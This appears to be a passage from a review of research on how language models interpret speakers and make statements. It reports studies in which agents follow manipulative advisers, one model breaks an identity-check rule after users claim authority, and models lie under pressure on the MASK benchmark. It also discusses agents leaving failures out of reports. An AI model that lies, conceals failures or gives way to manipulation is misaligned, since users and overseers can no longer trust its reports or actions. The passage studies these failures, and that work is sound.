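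Real participants should speak freely instead of choosing from a fixed list of utterances. Some would say "I'm getting the tea from the left cupboard", which reveals both their goal and their belief about where the tea is. One of the most useful results would be how often people do this without prompting, because the claim that speech reveals both depends on it.

The experiment should also vary what people gain from being understood. Some would earn a bonus if the observer guessed correctly, others if the observer guessed wrongly, and the rest would have no stake. The same payments should apply to people who only open doors, since they could also mislead the observer by opening the wrong door first. Without matching payments, a difference between words and actions might only reflect whether people were trying to communicate.

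The three views predict different results. If speech reveals both belief and desire, observers should recover both from the words even without being told about the bonuses. If speech only shifts the problem to working out the speaker's motives, observers should do well when they know what the speaker gains and much worse when they don't. If words and actions must be interpreted together, observers given both should identify the right combination of belief and desire far more often than those given only one, especially when the person has a false belief.

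The hardest cases would be those in which someone says "I'm getting the tea" but opens the cupboard that contains coffee. Some of these people would be lying and others would have missed the swap. If the researchers made lies and mistakes equally common, observers who always assumed the same one would be wrong half the time. To do better, they would have to find a difference in wording or behaviour between people who were lying and people who were mistaken.

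## Language models as listeners and as speakers

A language model that acts for someone has to infer what that person wants from what they type, and often has to judge whether adverts, advice and strangers are credible. When the model itself makes a false statement, its users have the same problem as the observers at the cupboards, who couldn't tell a lie from a mistake. Researchers have applied models of human speakers and listeners to both problems.

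### Who gains from the recommendation

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave language models the tests of vigilance that psychologists had given to people. In the first, the spying game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained. Like people, both models revised their estimates more after seeing the other player's real answer than after getting advice. But models that reasoned in writing first usually moved more than 60 per cent of the way towards the other player's number, whereas people had moved about a third.

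The second experiment used the recommendations from strangers, friends and partners who might earn a bonus. In separate conversations, ten language models rated the recommended option, how far they trusted each speaker and how much each speaker stood to gain. Wu and colleagues put the trust and gain ratings into the benevolence model and checked whether it predicted the ratings of the option. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.91 for GPT-4o, about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the advice itself but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the advice, so in that role its ratings had almost no sensible relation to the speakers' motives.

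In the third experiment, the researchers removed the brand names from 300 sponsored segments of YouTube videos. They tried four versions of the prompt, then added a reminder to consider the channel's intentions and incentives.

| Model | Short stories | Real adverts | Real adverts with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
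| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The fit was better for short adverts than for long ones, so the extra detail in long adverts probably made the models worse at taking motives into account. But the drop has other possible explanations. In the stories, each model judged all 16 speakers in one conversation, which made the differences in trust and payment obvious, while it judged every advert in a fresh conversation. All the YouTube channels had also taken money, so their incentives may have varied less than a bonus that ranged from nothing to $1,000. And the correlations only measure whether a model's ratings are consistent with one another, as nobody checked whether the products were good.

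### Taking advice that the model rates as bad

Newer models have a similar weakness when they act on advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 24 tasks built from real material. The agents had to find a safe download among websites that carried viruses, pick the best listing in an online marketplace that included a scam, or choose which of four code changes repaired a security flaw. A second model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent suggestions that were either helpful or designed to make the agent fail. The agents were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8.

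On average, the agents solved about 71 per cent of the tasks alone, 91 per cent with a helpful adviser and 31 per cent with a harmful one. Agents that did well alone were not reliably better at resisting bad advice.

Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). Harmful suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. So the models often followed bad advice even though they could usually recognise it when asked to rate it. Adding a warning to the instructions that the advice might be manipulative raised the success rate with a harmful adviser only to about 49 per cent. This weakens a possible Gricean defence of the agents, that an operator who mentions an adviser in the instructions presumably expects the agent to listen.

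A procedure that separates evaluation from action raised it to 67 per cent. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends. Another, which never sees the adviser's words, gives that action a value $v$, and a third chooses an action without any advice. The procedure keeps a running estimate $\lambda$ of how helpful the adviser is, treats $(1+v)/2$ as the chance of such a suggestion from a helpful adviser, and updates:

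$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \alpha\,|v|\,\big(P(\text{helpful} \mid v) - \lambda\big)$$

The agent follows the advice only if $\lambda$ is higher than its own estimated success rate. Suppose that rate is 0.7, $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, as in the experiments. After a suggestion with a value of 0.8, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the adviser is helpful at 0.9, and $\lambda$ moves part of the way there, to 0.66. This is still below 0.7, so the agent ignores the adviser. A second, equally good suggestion raises $\lambda$ to 0.77, and the agent then follows the advice. Because of this caution, the procedure lowered the success rate with a helpful adviser from 91 to about 74 per cent, which is barely better than having no adviser.

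### Correction or manipulation

An agent that never changes its mind is safe from manipulation but can't learn from a user who is right. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured how well seven models resisted manipulation and accepted correction. They selected questions that a model answered consistently, either rightly or wrongly. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong.

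If $H$ is how often the model gives in to a user who is right and $F$ how often it gives in to one who is wrong, then its *sensitivity* $d'$ and *bias* $c$ are:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity measures how well the model distinguishes the two users, and a negative bias means it gives in easily. Three invented agents show why both numbers matter.

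| Agent | Gives in when the user is right | Gives in when the user is wrong | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Stubborn | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Discerning | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |

If a test only counted how often users talked an agent out of correct answers, the stubborn agent would look much safer than the compliant one, even though it is no better at telling who is right.

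The newest models in the study, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, did best, with sensitivities between 1.5 and 1.8. They gave in to a mistaken user at most 25 per cent of the time, though they also accepted fewer valid corrections than the other models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three sizes of Ministral 3 had sensitivities below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96 per cent of the time whether or not the user was right, so its sensitivity couldn't be estimated reliably.

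Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give in. It also made four models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the three Ministrals, worse at telling whether the user was right, even though the cited books were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, which gave an extra clue to any model that knew the books. More forceful wording had little effect on most models and made the two GPT-6 models less likely to give in. An instruction to change an answer only for reasons that survived re-examination mainly made models less likely to change their answers at all. When users claimed authority, this instruction cut the rate at which Llama gave in to mistaken users from 97 to 11 per cent, but it also cut its acceptance of valid corrections from 99 to 38 per cent.

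Basta and colleagues then had the models work as customer-support agents, which were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models, including Llama, never broke this rule. Ministral 3B broke it in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the user claimed authority. This task was much easier than the question-answering task, because a system message indicated whether to comply and the models didn't have to judge whether the user was honest.

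### Whether the listener reasons about a speaker

A language model could reach the same answers as an RSA listener without reasoning about the speaker, for example by having learned what people usually conclude from a phrase. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assertion and Belief* with a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but it is absurd to assert, because asserting that it is raining normally implies that you believe it.

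The researchers tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and K2-Horizon families. Nearly all of them treated the sentence as worse than an ordinary one and better than a contradiction, as people do. With reasoning switched on, the models' acceptance of the sentence rose by 53 percentage points when the character, Robin, merely read "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and added that she didn't believe it. A similar change of setting raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 points. The models therefore responded to what Robin was doing as well as to her words.

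Zheng and colleagues then described Robin's evidence and beliefs to each model and asked what she would say. Separately, they gave the model her words and asked which situation she was in. A listener that follows RSA should name only situations in which it would expect the speaker to use those words.

Most of the models failed this check. Suppose Robin has seen engineering reports that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most models predicted that she would say it isn't safe, and ruled out "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is." But when they were given that sentence to explain, they accepted this Robin as a likely speaker. Depending on the model family, models as listeners accepted 2 to 34 per cent of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, and 27 to 58 per cent with reasoning switched on. In their written reasoning, the Qwen models and Haiku usually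 named Moore, which suggests that they were recalling his puzzle instead of working out Robin's state of mind.

People don't always reason about the speaker either, as the later versions of the coloured-shapes game showed. A remembered rule works well for a familiar sentence, but it is less reliable when a speaker says something unusual or takes back what they implied.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested how models respond when someone takes back an implicature. For example, Bo asks how he can help, and Aya says, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." Bo can infer that Cai needs him to buy drinks, but Aya then adds that Cai must have done it by now. The researchers collected 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up that cancelled or weakened it. A listener had to judge the implied belief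 more likely than not, then lower its probability after the follow-up.

| Source of the conversation | People | Best model (Qwen 3 32B with reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Written for research | 90% | 76% |
| Recorded telephone calls | 72% | 40% |

Models matched people on "some" and "not all", but this is weak evidence of understanding because Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B chose the right interpretation every time even when the researchers removed the sentence that was supposed to imply it.

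GPT-5.4 revised its answers correctly on only 32 per cent of the telephone calls. The scoring probably understates its ability, because the researchers had to estimate its probabilities from ten sampled answers. If it answered "true" ten times before the follow-up and ten times after, it received no credit, even if its confidence had fallen. The researchers could read the open models' probabilities directly, so any fall in confidence counted.

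### Speakers who know different things

A model may also have to account for what a speaker can see, as listeners did with Laura's letters. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026), models built a structure from toy blocks. Three "directors" each saw one side of the finished structure and gave instructions to a "builder", who saw none of its sides.

A single builder that could see all three sides finished about 92 per cent of the structure, although it also received suggestions of legal moves. When the knowledge was divided among the directors, teams that used GPT-4.1-mini in every role added only 5.8 percentage points to what was there at the start. Prompting the builder to think about what the directors meant raised this to 8.7 points. With GPT-5.4-mini as the directors, the same builder showed no clear benefit from the prompt, adding 7.9 points without it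 and 8.4 with it. VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4-mini gives instructions that work even for a listener who takes them literally. False or irrelevant instructions reduced performance more than ambiguous ones.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) studies speakers who differ in how much a listener can infer from their words. Two speakers, Pia and Lisa, instruct a builder and sometimes leave out the colour or number of blocks. When Pia does this, the builder can always assume that the missing detail matches the previous structure. With Lisa, that assumption is right in only 4 of 12 cases. GPT 5.1 became less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's, by 0.6 on a four-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence differed by 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.1.

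In a second experiment, the models could ask a question before building. They earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for an incorrect one, and lost 5 for asking a question. A builder who asks can therefore count on 5 points, while one who guesses and is right with probability $p$ expects $20p - 10$. Asking is better whenever $p$ is below 0.75, so a builder who knew both speakers would always ask Lisa about missing details and never ask Pia.

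| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both speakers | 0 | 12 | 100% |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89% |

GPT 5.1 had most clearly identified Lisa as unreliable, but it never asked her anything. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly everything they left out. As with the harmful adviser, a model's judgement of a speaker poorly predicted how it would act. Tests that only have models interpret a remark will therefore miss some of their mistakes.

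### Lies and mistakes

When a language model says something false, it may have the facts wrong, or it may have the right answer available and say something else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to separate these cases by asking about the same fact with and without pressure to say something false. They applied pressure by, for example, having the model write a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass. Without pressure, they asked the main question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, added two related questions. If these answers agreed, the researchers took them as the model's belief $B$. If the statement under pressure, $S$, differed from $B$, the benchmark recorded a lie.

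Suppose the fact is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. It was 11.4 per cent.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | MASK result | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | Below | Lie | The model treats the task as writing lines for a character |
| Below | Below | Honest but inaccurate | The model has the right answer and withholds it both times |
| Varies | Below | No belief, so no lie | The model knows the answer, but the wording confuses it |

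Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 and earlier. Among ten well-known ones, the share of answers that were lies ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest, so a test that only counts true answers could rate a model as more honest just because it knows more.

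The method assumes that the neutral answer is sincere, which seems reasonable for plain facts. It would fail for a model that had its own reason to hide something, because such a model could give the same false answer with or without pressure and be counted as honest. Ren and colleagues checked their results by asking GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied, and its replies agreed with the benchmark 84 per cent of the time. But this check also relies on the model answering sincerely. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that one of the benchmark's six types of prompt doesn't ask for a belief, because the prompt itself supplies the facts.

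Lying also requires an intention to mislead, which the benchmark doesn't measure. Its designers wrote situations in which a false statement could plausibly deceive someone, and inferred the intention from that. They looked for a goal separately, by estimating how strongly each model preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, over dishonest ones, such as hiding a product's defect. Models with a stronger preference for honest outcomes tended to lie less, with a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude. This is some evidence that the lies reflect a model's preferences and not just confusion about the task.

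Whether a language model "believes" anything is still disputed, and Ren and colleagues don't claim to settle it. They call an answer a belief if it stays the same across related questions without pressure, and they found that larger models' answers were more consistent in this way. VanderHoeven and colleagues describe models as breaking Grice's maxims but say they don't attribute any intention to them. These limited senses may be enough for predicting what a model will say.

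MASK covers only false statements, but a model can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose an agent's report on its work doesn't mention that a file it needed was missing. The agent may be concealing a failure, or it may not have considered the obstacle worth reporting. A user can allow for such omissions without knowing the cause. If one task in five hits an obstacle and the model mentions 60 per cent of them, there is still a 9 per cent chance of an obstacle when the report mentions none. Fixing the problem does require knowing the cause, because a model that conceals failures needs different training from one that misjudges what is worth reporting.

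### Estimating what a model cares about

Another approach is to treat the model as an RSA speaker and find the utility that best explains its choice of words. Liu and colleagues did this in 2024 with seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model played the guide who tells tourists what mushrooms are worth, and the researchers estimated the weight $\eta$ it gave to usefulness as opposed to truth. They could compare two of the models before and after training on human preferences, and both became more truthful and more useful. Reasoning before answering shifted the weight towards usefulness, with very strong evidence in four of the seven models, and led most models to say more false things.

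GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo always told the truth and were usually helpful. This doesn't determine the weight $\eta$ precisely. In the mushroom patch described earlier, exaggerating the value of spots earns the tourist 0.22 more than stating it correctly, but a false statement lowers the speaker's truth score by 2. A speaker who always picks the better message will therefore tell the truth for any $\eta$ below 0.90. To find out how much a truthful model values honesty, researchers have to offer it lies that are much more useful than the truth.

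Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, fitted the three-goal model of polite speech, with separate weights for informing, for kindness and for how the speaker wants to appear:

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}$$

Researchers gave Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 stories about someone who had baked a cake or written a poem, told them what the speaker really thought of it, and had them choose one of eight replies. The researchers also asked the models which replies were literally true of which opinions, so they didn't have to assume that the models interpreted "not amazing" as people do. They then estimated the three weights.

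The model versions that reasoned before answering gave more weight to information than to kindness. Telling a model to be informative or kind shifted its weights in the expected direction, but by more than the same instructions had shifted people's. Murthy and colleagues also tracked two smaller open models through training on human preferences, using two sets of feedback and two training methods. These weights on information and kindness changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method.

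The fitted weights predicted new choices better than random weights did, with an average squared error of 0.03 compared with 0.06, but other accounts could also explain these choices. Some versions of the question asked what a character would say, so the weights may partly describe how the model expects people to talk. The short list of replies is another limitation, which *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) finds in most models of politeness. Since a short instruction can change the weights so much, weights estimated under one prompt may not predict well what the model will say under another.
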